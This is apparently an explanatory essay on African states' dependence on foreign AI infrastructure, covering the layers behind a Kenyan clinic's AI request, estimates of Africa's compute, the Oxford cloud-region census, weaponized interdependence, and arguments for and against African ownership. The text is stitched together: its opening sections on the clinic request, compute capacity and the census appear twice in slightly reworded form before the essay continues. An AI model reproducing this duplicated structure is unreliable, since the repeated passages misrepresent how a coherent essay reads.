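# African states' dependence on foreign AI infrastructure

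## What African states obtain from abroad and how suppliers can use it

African governments, firms and public services rely on AI models, chips, data centres, cables and satellites that foreign companies own and foreign governments can regulate. Hardly any country makes all of these itself, so some dependence is normal. People disagree about how this dependence affects a state's power to decide how people on its territory use AI. Some want African ownership of the hardware, some would buy the service abroad and spend the money on something else, and others would focus on negotiating terms with suppliers. They disagree partly about facts, such as how likely a supplier is to withdraw and how much a local data centre would help if it did.

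### One request from a clinic in Kenya

Suppose a nurse at a Kenyan clinic types a question about a drug dose into an app. The app sends the question over the internet to a language model that stays on its supplier's servers (API access). The model produces an answer (inference, as opposed to training), which is sent back to the app. Getting that answer depends on seven things that somebody owns or controls.

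A mobile phone in Africa is probably Chinese or Korean and probably runs American software. *Africa's Digital Edge* (Bômont and Marangio, 2026), a brief for the European Union's security studies institute, reports that Transsion, Huawei and Xiaomi together held 38% of Africa's mobile phone market in 2024, Samsung 34% and Apple 15%. Android, Windows and iOS held 94% of the operating system market.

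The mobile network is the most African of the layers. MTN of South Africa has 23% of the continent's market, ahead of Vodacom, a subsidiary of Britain's Vodafone (16%), Orange of France (12%) and Airtel of India (11%). Much of the equipment comes from China. But an operator in Kenya has a Kenyan licence, masts in the country and staff in Nairobi, so it has to take the Kenyan regulator's orders seriously. Most of the suppliers described below are not exposed to local regulators in this way.

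The clinic's question leaves the coast by undersea cable, or goes by satellite from the clinic's roof if the clinic uses a service such as Starlink. Google's Equiano and Meta's 2Africa are among the newer cables. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (Agbeyangi and Lukose, 2026) notes that the ownership and governance of undersea cables are often opaque. A country can depend on very few of these links. Nigeria's eight cables carry over 95% of its internet traffic, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *African infrastructure boom fails to close global 'compute' gap*. *Take the Train* (Manouan, Anagbah and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly half of the traffic between African countries passes through exchange points outside the continent.

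The question then reaches a cloud region, a cluster of linked data centres in one area. It is usually owned by a hyperscaler, one of the few companies that run cloud data centres worldwide, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. For African users, the region is usually in Europe or North America. Manouan and colleagues cite median round trips of 74 to 84 milliseconds from Africa to Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, compared with 12 to 15 for users in Europe and North America. Nobody waiting for a typed answer about a dose would notice the delay, but it affects spoken services more.

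The data centres use GPUs, the type of chip on which developers train and run most AI models. Manouan and colleagues report that Nvidia, an American company, had about 94% of the market in early 2025 and AMD, also American, had the rest. These figures leave out the chips that Google and Amazon, both American companies, design for their own data centres. Most of the manufacturing happens in Taiwan. ORF Middle East (2026) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC has two-thirds to over 70% of the market for making chips to other firms' designs.

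The model most likely belongs to an American company, which can close a customer's account, leave a country, or suspend a model altogether. Anthropic's models were suspended in June 2026.

Finally, the app's developer usually has to pay for the service. Cloud companies ask for an international bank card, but credit card ownership in sub-Saharan Africa averaged only 4.2% in the 2021 World Bank survey that Manouan and colleagues cite. Hardly any cloud companies accept mobile money, which much of the region uses for payments. Prices are in dollars, so when the naira or the cedi falls, the same service costs more in Nigeria or Ghana without any decision by the supplier.

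Ownership alone does not settle who can interrupt the request or who can read it.

| Layer | Who can stop the request | Who can see the data |
|---|---|---|
| Phone | The operating system's owner, by blocking the app or the account | The app's developer, and anyone who controls the phone |
| Mobile network | The operator, or the Kenyan government through it | The operator sees which service the phone contacts and when |
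| Cable or satellite | The link's owner, or a government with authority over the owner or the landing point | The owner sees much the same outer details as the operator |
| Cloud region | The cloud company, its home government, or the government of the country where the building stands | The cloud company, to the extent that its contract and technical design allow |
| Chip | The chip's maker or its home government can stop new deliveries, but seldom a chip already at work | Normally nobody at this layer |
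| Model | The model's supplier or its home government | The supplier receives the full question and answer |
| Payment | The bank, the card network, or a government with authority over either | The bank and card network see the payer, amount and date |

Encryption explains most of the entries in the right-hand column. It hides the nurse's words from the companies that transmit them, but an ordinary hosted model has to process the text unencrypted. The parties best placed to read a patient's details are therefore also the ones Kenyan authorities can least easily reach.

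### How much computing capacity Africa has

Published estimates all indicate that Africa has very little compute (the processing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres, needed to train and run AI models), but they differ on the amount.

*The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) says Africa has under 2% of the world's data-centre capacity, but cites no source. Agbeyangi and Lukose put the share at under 1%. Neither paper measures it, and "under 2%" is the safer claim because it is true if either figure is right. Agbeyangi and Lukose also write that Africa has under 1% of the world's data centres, which is a different quantity because sites vary in size. This figure looks less reliable. They cite an industry listing of 256 data centres in Africa, against 540 in the United Kingdom alone, and 256 would be under 1% only if the world had more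 than 25,600.

The Guardian Nigeria reports an estimate that Africa accounts for about 0.3% of the world's public cloud use and 0.2% of its AI compute.

Syed and colleagues say the continent has roughly 15,000 GPUs, again without a reference, so the figure is best read as an order of magnitude. For scale, Meta used about 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train a single model, Llama 3 405B. A raw count also combines old and new chips. The public machines that Manouan and colleagues describe in Tunisia, Morocco, South Africa, Senegal and Côte d'Ivoire have about 150 GPUs in total, and the 24 in Côte d'Ivoire are of a design that current AI software largely no longer supports. If the 15,000 figure is right, nearly all of the GPUs must be elsewhere, presumably in commercial data centres.

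Price is part of the reason. A GPU costs the equivalent of 75% of GDP per person in Kenya and 69% in Senegal, according to *Bridging the new digital divide* by GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body. Many African developers therefore do without one. A United Nations Development Programme analysis of up to 11,000 data scientists on Zindi, an African competition platform, found that only 5% had the compute their projects needed. The others relied on Colab, a Google service with a free tier, so even the people learning to build African AI largely use a foreign company's machines.

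### The Oxford census of cloud regions

Location matters as well as quantity, because a government can most easily enforce its law on buildings in its own territory. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) used the websites and customer interfaces of six hyperscalers (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) to list every cloud region they offered in October 2023 and which of five Nvidia chips customers could rent in each. It found 187 regions in 39 countries, of which 101 regions, in 30 countries, had at least one of the chips.

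They then sorted countries by the best chip available:

- "Compute North": 17 countries, the United States and China among them, with the A100 of 2020 or the H100 of 2023, which are suitable for developing models.
- "Compute South": 13 countries with nothing better than the V100 of 2017, which is more useful for running finished models.
- "Compute Desert": all the rest, with no AI chips for rent from these companies.

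South Africa was the only African country with any cloud regions. It had three, one of which offered GPUs, all of them V100s. This put South Africa in the Compute South and every other African state in the Compute Desert.

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) repeated the exercise in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, adding three European providers. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that there were by then 225 regions, and that the 132 with AI chips were in 33 countries. South Africa was still the only African country among the 33. That result leaves out any regions elsewhere in Africa that lack AI chips. Agbeyangi and Lukose write that Microsoft has extended its Azure cloud to Lagos. If so, the Oxford team found no AI chips for rent there.

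The method has limits that matter for Africa. It records whether a type of chip is on offer, not how many there are, so a region with a handful of H100s scores the same as one with thousands. It leaves out university supercomputers and companies' private clusters. All nine providers are American, Chinese or European, so no African cloud company could have appeared, however well equipped. The labels are also rough, and "Compute South" somewhat understates what a country in that group could do. In *AI compute*, the OECD, which now runs a continuing version of the census, rates the V100 as good enough for fine-tuning (adapting an existing model), which is the realistic kind of model-building for most African developers.

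I find the 2025 paper's other contribution more useful than the labels.

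## What African states obtain from abroad and how suppliers can use it

African governments, firms and public services rely on AI models, chips, data centres, cables and satellites that foreign companies own and foreign governments can regulate. Hardly any country makes all of these things, so some dependence is normal. People disagree about how it affects a state's power to decide how people on its territory use AI. Some want Africans to own the machines, others would buy the service abroad and spend the money on something else, and others would concentrate on bargaining over terms. They differ partly over facts, such as how likely a supplier is to withdraw and how much a local data centre would help if it did.

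### One request from a clinic in Kenya

Suppose a nurse at a Kenyan clinic types a question about a drug dose into an app. The app sends the question over the internet to a language model that stays on its supplier's servers, an arrangement called API access. The model produces an answer, a process called inference (as opposed to training), and sends it back a few seconds later. Getting that answer depends on seven things that somebody owns or controls.

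A mobile phone in Africa is probably Chinese or Korean, and its software is probably American. *Africa's Digital Edge* (Bômont and Marangio, 2026), a brief for the European Union's security studies institute, puts the Chinese companies Transsion, Huawei and Xiaomi together at 38% of Africa's mobile phone market in 2024, Samsung at 34% and Apple at 15%. Android, Windows and iOS held 94% of the operating system market.

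The mobile network is the most African of the layers. MTN of South Africa has 23% of the continent's market, ahead of Vodacom, a subsidiary of Britain's Vodafone (16%), Orange of France (12%) and Airtel of India (11%). Much of the equipment comes from China. But an operator in Kenya needs a Kenyan licence and has masts and staff in the country, so it has to take a Kenyan regulator's orders seriously. African regulators lack this power over most of the suppliers described below.

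The clinic's question travels from the coast by undersea cable, or directly from the clinic by satellite if it uses a service such as Starlink. Google's Equiano and Meta's 2Africa are among the newer cables. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (Agbeyangi and Lukose, 2026) cites complaints that the ownership and governance of such cables are opaque. A country can depend on very few of these links. Nigeria's eight cables carry over 95% of its internet traffic, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *African infrastructure boom fails to close global 'compute' gap*. Even between African countries, nearly half of internet traffic passes through exchange points outside the continent, according to *Take the Train* (Manouan, Anagbah and colleagues, 2026).

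The question then reaches a cloud region, a cluster of linked data centres in one area. The region usually belongs to a hyperscaler, one of the few companies that run cloud data centres worldwide, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The regions that serve African users are mostly in Europe or North America. Manouan and colleagues cite median round-trip times of 74 to 84 milliseconds from Africa to Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, compared with 12 to 15 milliseconds for users in Europe and North America. Someone waiting for a typed answer about a dose would not notice the delay, but it affects spoken services more.

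In data centres, developers train and run most AI models on chips called GPUs. Manouan and colleagues attribute about 94% of the market in early 2025 to Nvidia and the rest to AMD, both American companies. These figures leave out the chips that Google and Amazon, which are also American, design for their own data centres. Most of the manufacturing happens in Taiwan. ORF Middle East (2026) puts the Taiwanese company TSMC's share of the market for making chips to other firms' designs at two-thirds to over 70%.

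The model most likely belongs to an American company, which can close one customer's account, leave a country, or suspend a model altogether. Anthropic's models were suspended in June 2026.

Finally, someone has to pay for the service, usually the app's developer, and cloud companies ask for an international bank card. Credit card ownership in sub-Saharan Africa averaged 4.2% in the 2021 World Bank survey that Manouan and colleagues cite, and hardly any cloud company accepts mobile money, which much of the region uses for payments. Prices are mostly in dollars, so when the naira or the cedi falls, the same service costs more in Nigeria or Ghana even if the supplier hasn't changed its price.

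Ownership alone does not settle who can interrupt the request or who can read it.

| Layer | Who can stop the request | Who can see the data |
|---|---|---|
| Phone | The operating system's owner, by blocking the app or the account | The app's developer, and anyone who controls the phone |
| Mobile network | The operator, or the Kenyan government through it | The operator sees which service the phone contacts and when |
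| Cable or satellite | The link's owner, or a government with authority over the owner or the landing point | The owner sees much the same outer details as the operator |
| Cloud region | The cloud company, its home government, or the government of the country where the building stands | The cloud company, as far as its contract and technical design allow |
| Chip | The chip's maker or its home government can stop new deliveries, but seldom a chip already at work | Normally nobody at this layer |
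| Model | The model's supplier or its home government | The supplier receives the full question and answer |
| Payment | The bank, the card network, or a government with authority over either | The bank and card network see the payer, amount and date |

Encryption explains most of the entries in the right-hand column. It hides the nurse's words from the companies that carry them, but an ordinary hosted model has to process readable text. Kenyan authorities therefore have the least reach over the parties best able to read a patient's details.

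### How much computing capacity Africa has

All published figures show that Africa has very little compute (the processing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres, needed to train and run AI models), though estimates of the amount vary.

The safer figure for Africa's share of the world's data-centre capacity is under 2%, which Syed, Silaghi and colleagues (2026) give in *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* without citing a source. Agbeyangi and Lukose put the share of capacity under 1%. Elsewhere they say the continent has under 1% of the world's data centres, which is a different quantity, since one large site can hold more computers than fifty small ones. The two capacity figures are compatible because both are upper limits, and neither paper measures the share itself. The figure for the number of sites looks less reliable. Agbeyangi and Lukose cite an industry listing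 of about 256 data centres in Africa, against 540 in the United Kingdom alone, and 256 would be under 1% only if the world had more than 25,600.

The Guardian Nigeria reports an estimate that Africa accounts for around 0.3% of the world's public cloud use and 0.2% of its AI compute.

Syed and colleagues put the continent's stock at roughly 15,000 GPUs, again without a reference. The figure is best read as an order of magnitude, and it counts old and new chips alike. For comparison, Meta used about 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips to train a single model, Llama 3 405B. The public machines that Manouan and colleagues describe in Tunisia, Morocco, South Africa, Senegal and Côte d'Ivoire have about 150 GPUs in total, and many of those are too old for techniques that current models rely on. If the 15,000 figure is right, nearly all the GPUs must be elsewhere, presumably in commercial data centres.

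African states depend on foreign computing partly because of the price of hardware. A GPU costs 75% of GDP per person in Kenya and 69% in Senegal, according to *Bridging the new digital divide* by GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body. Many African developers therefore do without one. Manouan and colleagues cite a United Nations Development Programme analysis of up to 11,000 data scientists on Zindi, an African competition platform, which found that 5% had enough compute for their projects. The others relied on Colab, a Google service with a free tier.

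### The Oxford census of cloud regions

Location matters as well as quantity, because a government can most easily enforce its law on data centres in its own territory. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) used company websites and customer interfaces to list every cloud region that six hyperscalers (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) offered in October 2023, and recorded which of five Nvidia chips customers could rent in each. It found 187 regions in 39 countries, of which 101 regions, in 30 countries, had at least one of the chips.

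They then sorted countries by the best chip available:

- "Compute North": 17 countries, the United States and China among them, with the A100 of 2020 or the H100 of 2023, which are suitable for developing models.
- "Compute South": 13 countries with nothing better than the V100 of 2017, which is more useful for running finished models.
- "Compute Desert": all the rest, with no AI chips for rent from these companies.

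South Africa was the only African country with a cloud region. It had three, and the one with GPUs offered only the V100. That put South Africa in the Compute South and every other African state in the Compute Desert.

In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) repeated the count with three European providers added. They found 225 regions, of which 132, in 33 countries, had AI chips, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. South Africa was still the only African country among the 33, though the list leaves out countries whose regions have no AI chips. Agbeyangi and Lukose write that Microsoft has extended its Azure cloud to Lagos; if so, the Oxford team found no AI chips for rent there.

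The method has limits that matter particularly for Africa. It records whether a type of chip is available, not how many there are, so a region with a handful of H100s scores the same as one with thousands. It leaves out university supercomputers and companies' private clusters. Because all nine providers it covers are American, Chinese or European, it also misses any African cloud company, however well equipped. The labels are rough too. In *AI compute*, the OECD, which now runs a continuing version of the census, rates the V100 as good enough for fine-tuning (adapting an existing model). Manouan and colleagues regard adaptation as the practical route for many African developers, so "Compute South" somewhat understates what a country in that group could do.

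Hawkins and colleagues distinguish three levels of control, which are more useful than the labels: whether the chips are on a country's territory, whose companies own the data centres, and whose companies supply the chips. South Africa has chips on its territory but, as far as the census shows, relies on foreign companies to own the data centres and supply the chips. American companies run 87 of the 132 regions with AI chips, Chinese companies 39 and European ones six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI development*. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and reports American operators in 18% of them, but in 48% by value. These shares are rough, because the researchers could not identify an operator for over half the projects.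 Chinese operators were prominent in Ghana, Zambia and Senegal. A Chinese-run data centre in Zambia may come under Chinese law as well as Zambian law, which matters for the many data centres that African governments and companies now plan.

### Why supply runs through a few hubs

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) offers a theory of how such concentration arises and how governments can use it. The paper is about bank payments and the internet, but much of its reasoning also applies to AI infrastructure.

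Global business can be described as a network of nodes, such as banks, companies and computers, with ties between them. Newcomers tend to connect to nodes that already have many ties, because a service is often worth more to each user when others use it, large providers have lower costs, and central firms learn more from the activity they handle. A few nodes therefore grow into hubs. To compete with a hub, a rival needs a better service and also has to get many users to switch at about the same time. Companies build hubs to make money, without considering foreign policy, but each hub is under some government's authority, very often that of the United States.

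That government can use a hub in two ways. It can deny others access or penalise them for using it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, or it can collect the information that passes through, which they call the panopticon effect. To do either, it needs the hub on its territory, as well as laws and agencies that can make the company comply. In their account, the United States and its allies could both collect information and deny access through SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international transfers. The United States could also collect information through the internet, but in 2019 it had no institutions for cutting other states off from it.

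AI supply has hubs of this kind. Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that one Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Their interviews with experts suggest that the cloud hubs formed because providers put their best chips in the United States, where the first large group of model developers was, and that providers had little reason to build near developers elsewhere, who could send training jobs across the ocean with little loss. Inference spread more widely because users notice delay.

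The United States also has the institutions to restrict access to chips. It has used export controls, laws that require government permission to send goods or technology abroad, to keep advanced GPUs from China, and the 2023 census found no H100s for rent there. For surveillance (the panopticon effect), the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American law enforcement demand data from American companies wherever the data centre is, and China's National Intelligence Law may also apply abroad. Ghana, Zambia and Zimbabwe recently declined health deals with the United States over concerns about data, Bômont and Marangio report.

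Farrell and Newman attribute the rival view to Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who hold that dependence tends to run both ways and that lopsided networks even out as more hubs appear. The claim of mutual dependence looks weak for Africa. If the continent accounts for 0.3% of public cloud use, a hyperscaler could lose all of it with little effect on its business. The claim that networks even out is more plausible, since China now runs a sizeable minority of the hubs. Farrell and Newman also exempt from their argument commodities that many suppliers sell without a shared network, a description that fits phones fairly well but not advanced chips.

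### Who or what interrupts the service

When an AI service stops working, a nurse using it sees the same error message whatever the cause, but different causes call for different precautions. S&P Global's *Compute sovereignty* distinguishes technical failure, geopolitical action and regulatory intervention. For an African buyer, it is more useful to ask who decided to interrupt the service.

Sometimes a supplier cuts off service by its own decision, because a customer has missed a payment or broken the terms of use, or because the market is too small to be worth serving. A contract with a second supplier is a reasonable protection against this. In other cases the supplier's home government orders the cutoff through an export control or a sanction, and a second supplier helps only if it has a different home government. A health ministry that splits its work between Amazon, Microsoft and Google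 is protected if it has a dispute with one of them, but a US government order could still cut it off from all three. The two kinds of cutoff can be hard to tell apart, as when a company unsure of the law withdraws further than the law requires.

Unlike a deliberate cutoff, an outage is accidental, as when a cable breaks or a data centre loses power, and it comes with no demand. The remedy is spare routes and spare machines. A supplier or government that threatens a cutoff may get a state to change a decision without ever interrupting the service, so counting interruptions will miss this kind of leverage.

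### The three abilities at stake

AI sovereignty here means a state's practical ability to decide how people use, supply and regulate AI on its territory. Writers disagree on whether this requires ownership. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) separates legal sovereignty (jurisdiction and formal ownership) from operational sovereignty (what a state or operator can actually do). Operational sovereignty is the one to test, and it is easier to test in parts.

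**Setting rules.** A state has the ability to set AI rules if suppliers change their systems to comply, and if its officials can check that they have and impose penalties that matter to them. For example, Kenya could require any model that gives dosing advice to pass a test on Kenyan treatment guidelines, but passing the law would not be enough to give it this ability. Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying?* calls the capacity to carry out one's own AI policy domestic sovereignty. Lehdonvirta and colleagues expect it to depend heavily on whether a country has data centres on its territory. A Compute South country could control which models run in its data centres, while poor countries in the Compute Desert have few prospects of governing AI through compute. They acknowledge that a large market can substitute for local data centres, as it does for the European Union.

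**Investigating harm.** If the answer was wrong and a patient died, the authorities would need to know what the nurse typed, what the model answered, which version of the model was used, and whether the supplier had seen the error before. A state can investigate such a case if it can obtain those records and question people who understand them soon enough to prevent the next one. It must also be able to have someone independent run the same question on the same version. Records that the supplier provides only as a favour, or that arrive years later through the supplier's home government, would not be enough.

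**Withstanding a cutoff.** Whether a state can withstand a cutoff has to be judged for a particular service, over a set period and against a set standard. For example, a clinic withstands a cutoff if it goes back to a printed dosing manual for a month and makes no more errors than before. A hospital system fails the test if it can no longer find its patients' records. The state should also be able to refuse demands made under threat of a cutoff. This is harder to observe because a government that gives in has good reason to keep quiet about it.

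## The case for owning AI infrastructure in Africa

Advocates of African-owned AI infrastructure point out that whoever owns a data centre or a model can withdraw it, raise its price or inspect what passes through it, and that a customer who objects may have to do so in a foreign court. Foreign vendors provide 80 to 90% of Africa's cloud services, according to work by Geci Karuri-Sebina of the Wits School of Governance described in *The illusion of African AI sovereignty* (Moloto, 2026). Advocates propose that African countries build capacity at home, or jointly with neighbours where one country could not afford it or use all of it.

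The case for ownership depends on two claims. The first is that suppliers have power over their customers and will use it, and the second is that ownership removes that power. Most of the writing in favor of ownership supports the first claim much better than the second.

### Dependency theory

The older form of the argument is about trade in goods. Around 1950 the economists Raúl Prebisch and Hans Singer argued that countries exporting raw materials would have to export more and more of them to buy the same manufactured goods. A country that once paid for a tractor with ten tonnes of coffee, for example, might need fifteen a generation later. They gave two main reasons. As people get richer, they spend a smaller share of their income on food and raw materials. And when farmers become more efficient, competition passes the saving on to buyers as lower prices, but when industrial companies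 do, they and their workers keep more of the saving as higher profits and wages.

Later writers, including Andre Gunder Frank and, on Africa, Walter Rodney and Samir Amin, argued that this kind of trade also kept poor countries poor. Profits went abroad, as did the experience of doing difficult work, so a country that exported cocoa did not learn to make machinery. This part of dependency theory matters most for AI. African Business' *Building AI on African terms* (2026) gives a present-day version, in which Africa supplies labour, data and customers while foreign companies own the models and the computing. Its main example is the Kenyan workers who earned less than $2 an hour labelling toxic text to train AI models.

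Trade on unequal terms does not always have this result. South Korea and Taiwan became rich while trading heavily with richer countries. But their governments also pushed domestic companies into products that were harder to make, which is roughly what advocates of African ownership want to do with AI.

### Digital colonialism and data colonialism

Michael Kwet applied this kind of reasoning to computing in a 2019 article that uses South Africa as a case study. According to the abstract in Statewatch's *The new issue of Race and Class*, American multinationals control the "architecture" of digital systems (software, hardware and network connectivity), and this control leads to economic and political domination.

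Kwet's later essay *Digital colonialism* explains how cloud services create dependence. Free software lets users inspect and change the code on their own computers. A cloud service takes that freedom away even if its code is free, because it runs on the company's machines. The company also uses data collected from its users to improve the service, which attracts more users. Kwet therefore argues that corporate ownership of the infrastructure keeps the South in "a situation of permanent dependency". The essay reports that Microsoft had contracts with at least five of South Africa's nine provincial education departments, and that it tried to stop African governments from adopting Linux, a free operating system. This is good evidence that a supplier will work to keep its customers, but weaker evidence that it can make a government change an unrelated policy.

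Abeba Birhane, then a doctoral student in Dublin, puts more weight on how imports affect local products. In *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020), she argues that companies now pursue the kind of control that colonial governments once took by force, and that the AI they bring fits African needs badly. She also argues that imported tools hinder the development of local ones, which leads to dependence. As evidence, she quotes a claim that Nigeria imports 90% of the software it uses and that local developers mostly make add-ons for foreign packages. The figure shows how dependent Nigeria was, but not why, since a weak local industry could equally well be the reason for the imports.

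Birhane says she rejects a business model and has no objection to Western AI as such. Some of her own examples suggest that local ownership would not be enough. One of the harshest concerns Vumacam, a South African company whose camera software tended to flag Black people, often manual workers, for "unusual behaviour". She also criticises Safaricom, in which the Kenyan government held a 35% stake, for profiting from the debts of poor Kenyans.

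The third version comes from *Data colonialism* (Couldry and Mejias, 2018), which uses the word "colonialism" literally. It argues that the long-run function of historical colonialism was to seize resources and make the seizure seem normal, and that companies now do the same with records of everyday life. The argument depends on the claim, made in *Making data colonialism liveable* (Couldry and Mejias, 2019), that data exists because a company has arranged a service so that using it leaves a record. Data in this view is unlike oil, which exists before anyone collects it, and people can contest the arrangement that produces it.

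Couldry and Mejias therefore see law as the main remedy, on the scale of the European Union's data protection regulation or larger. Their list of companies that depend on such data includes China's Alibaba and Tencent as well as American companies. By the same reasoning, an African company that harvested a nurse's questions for profit would also be practising data colonialism.

None of these authors proposes state-owned data centres as the remedy. Kwet wants technology that puts control "directly into the hands of the people", and Birhane wants local technology that serves the most vulnerable, with safeguards for individual rights. A government that cites them in support of a national data centre must also argue that it will run the centre in the interests of the people whose data is stored there.

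### What African governments have put in writing

Official documents are milder than the academic ones. The sentence that comes closest to the colonialism argument is in the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024): "External influence from AI technologies developed outside Africa may undermine national sovereignty". The strategy lists this among risks to African values, beside election manipulation and unlawful surveillance, so it concerns influence on society rather than the risk of a supplier withdrawing its service.

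The strategy says existing supply meets only about 10% of the continent's demand for data centres. It calls for investment in computing and for African countries to be able to "self-manage their data and AI". It also raises the concern that "a handful of companies" can use most of the data on Africa's population. But it recommends more partnership with companies "to access advanced AI technologies and expertise". In a later communiqué, the African Union committed to developing digital infrastructure and compute collaboratively. Read together, these texts favour more African capacity, built partly with foreign help.

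Ministers and officials signed the *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) at a summit in Kigali in April 2025. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, said there that Africa "must not be just a market for AI but an active player", according to *Key takeaways from the Global AI Summit on Africa* (Ochieng, 2025). In AI Expo Africa's copy of the declaration, the signatories promise "distributed sovereign compute infrastructure" for all regions of the continent and an "Africa-first" approach to buying AI. They do not define "sovereign", so the term might cover a foreign company's data centre on African soil or only one that Africans own, and advocates of either can cite the declaration.

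Fifty-two states signed the declaration, a count also given in Deneys' *A is for Africa*. Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of the Congo are not on the list of signatories. The 54 signatories reported in *Historic Declaration On Artificial Intelligence Launched At Global AI Summit On Africa* (Omilana, 2025) include the African Union and Smart Africa, an alliance that promotes digital development.

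iAfrica reports that, among Africa's four largest technology economies, Nigeria, Egypt and Kenya have each published a policy since January 2025 that treats dependence on American technology companies as a threat to security and sovereignty, and that South Africa reached the same conclusion in a draft it later withdrew. This is a press summary of four long documents, which may differ more than it suggests. Even in the summary, the governments want more control over the terms on which they deal with Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta, which does not necessarily mean they want to own everything those companies provide.

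### Investment from within Africa

The Institute for Security Studies, a think tank, makes the clearest demand for African ownership. Its *Infrastructure a must to boost Africa’s artificial intelligence sovereignty* (2026) begins with some experts' complaint that the African Union is trying to regulate something Africa does not own. It argues that countries and companies that own AI infrastructure "could leverage their control to achieve strategic, economic or political goals". Foreign investment would leave that control with foreign owners, so the institute calls investment by African states and companies "the only path to meaningful sovereignty".

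The difficulty is money. The institute puts Africa's infrastructure needs at $130 billion to $170 billion a year and current investment at $80 billion, leaving a gap of $50 billion to $90 billion. Energy alone needs $64 billion a year by 2030. The same article describes the continent's financial resources as shrinking and does not show where African investors would find the difference. The Kigali signatories announced a $60 billion Africa AI Fund but did not require the capital to be African.

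The institute proposes the Grand Inga Dam, with a planned capacity of 43,200 megawatts, as a first step. Africa needs the electricity, since some 600 million people have none, but the dam is only loosely connected with AI. The article says that large language models need tens to hundreds of megawatts each, and a data centre drawing 100 megawatts would use about a quarter of 1% of Inga's capacity. Models small enough to run on a single machine need far less. The dam would also be in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, one of the states missing from the Kigali list, so a joint African programme built around it would first have to get that government to join.

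The institute's main point still holds, even though its example is weak. If the worry is that a foreign owner will use its control, more data centres built in Africa by that owner do not address it.

### The objection from Kenya

Bulelani Jani, whose name also appears as Jili, shares much of this diagnosis but doubts the government projects based on it. *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty* (Jani, 2026), which draws on research in Kenya, concludes that attempts at digital sovereignty can deepen dependence because they rely on foreign capital, infrastructure and expertise.

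Training is the main example. The Kenyan government wants to depend less on foreigners, so it supports courses in AI, cybersecurity and data science. These courses make global technology companies part of public institutions and teach what employers abroad want. They prepare many of the trainees for lower-value work. Kenya gains more skilled people, but its place in the world economy changes little, and the companies become more established in its institutions.

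AI projects that look African can also depend on foreign companies. iAfrica quotes Hilda Barasa of the Tony Blair Institute, a consultancy to governments, as saying that several open-source African AI initiatives take grants from Meta and run on Google's cloud.

Jani's article makes the mechanism plausible but does not measure its size. It does not compare Kenya's dependence before and after the courses, or with what would have happened if the government had done nothing. A Kenyan who learns data science from Microsoft might later start a company that competes with it. Jani also does not reject ownership, and argues that training risks reinforcing the existing hierarchy when it comes without ownership of platforms, control over data and a plan for moving into better work. An advocate of ownership could accept all of this and reply that Kenya has so far tried only training, the cheap part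 of the programme.

### What happened with oil

Oil offers a test of the objection, because many states did take ownership from foreign companies. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares companies that now sell "sovereign AI" to governments with the British and American oil companies that worked in the Middle East in the twentieth century.

Under the early contracts, called concessions, a foreign company received exclusive rights to the oil in a territory and paid the government a royalty. In the 1970s new contracts gave the producing states more formal control. But states that could not examine what the companies were doing had little real authority over them. After nationalisation, many still needed foreign experts. Local workers had mostly learned to operate particular suppliers' machines, while engineering and research stayed abroad. British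 companies ran training programmes, but these aimed to make workers more productive and seldom produced people who could run an oil industry.

Jani describes something close to this in Kenya, and Yew and colleagues find signs of it in AI. Nvidia has trained over 100,000 developers in India as part of its sovereign AI work there. Its NeMo software for building models is open source, but using it in a working product requires a licence, which starts at $4,500 per GPU per year. At that price, a government with 1,000 GPUs would pay Nvidia another $4.5 million a year on top of what it paid for the chips.

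The history of oil nationalisation also supports the case for ownership, more than Yew and colleagues show. Nationalisation left the producing states short of expertise, but it gave them the revenue and a say over output and prices. Saudi Arabia nationalised Aramco gradually, raising its stake to 25% in 1973, 60% in 1974 and 100% by 1980, and it kept access to the American companies' staff and expertise while Saudis learned the business. Needing foreign skills at the start is therefore a poor reason for African states not to pursue ownership of AI infrastructure.

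However, the comparison with oil has a limit that weakens the case for ownership. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that foreign oil companies came to buy something the host country had, whereas AI companies come to sell. A state that took over an oil field could pay foreign engineers with oil revenue, but one that buys GPUs has to find customers for them and buy replacements from the supplier in a few years.

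### Building ownership in stages

The best reply to Jani is that states can acquire ownership one layer at a time, starting where Africans are already strong. African Business calls complete autonomy unrealistic in the near term and local data centres "necessary, but insufficient". It points out that African start-ups already build legal, health and education services on top of foreign models. African telecoms companies own networks and have paying customers, so they could expand into regional cloud services and computing. Owning these layers would be worthwhile even before Africa makes its own GPUs.

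A plan in stages can also stall at the first stage. Governments would need to check whether each stage has reduced their need for the supplier, which they can't do by counting the people trained or machines installed. Since nationalisation, Aramco has scored its suppliers on criteria such as training for Saudis, salaries paid to Saudis and research done in the country. For AI, Yew and colleagues suggest asking whether people are learning skills that work with any supplier's tools, and whether local institutions can modify a model without the supplier's software. A simple test for a Kenyan data centre would be whether its own engineers could run it for a month without the supplier's staff.

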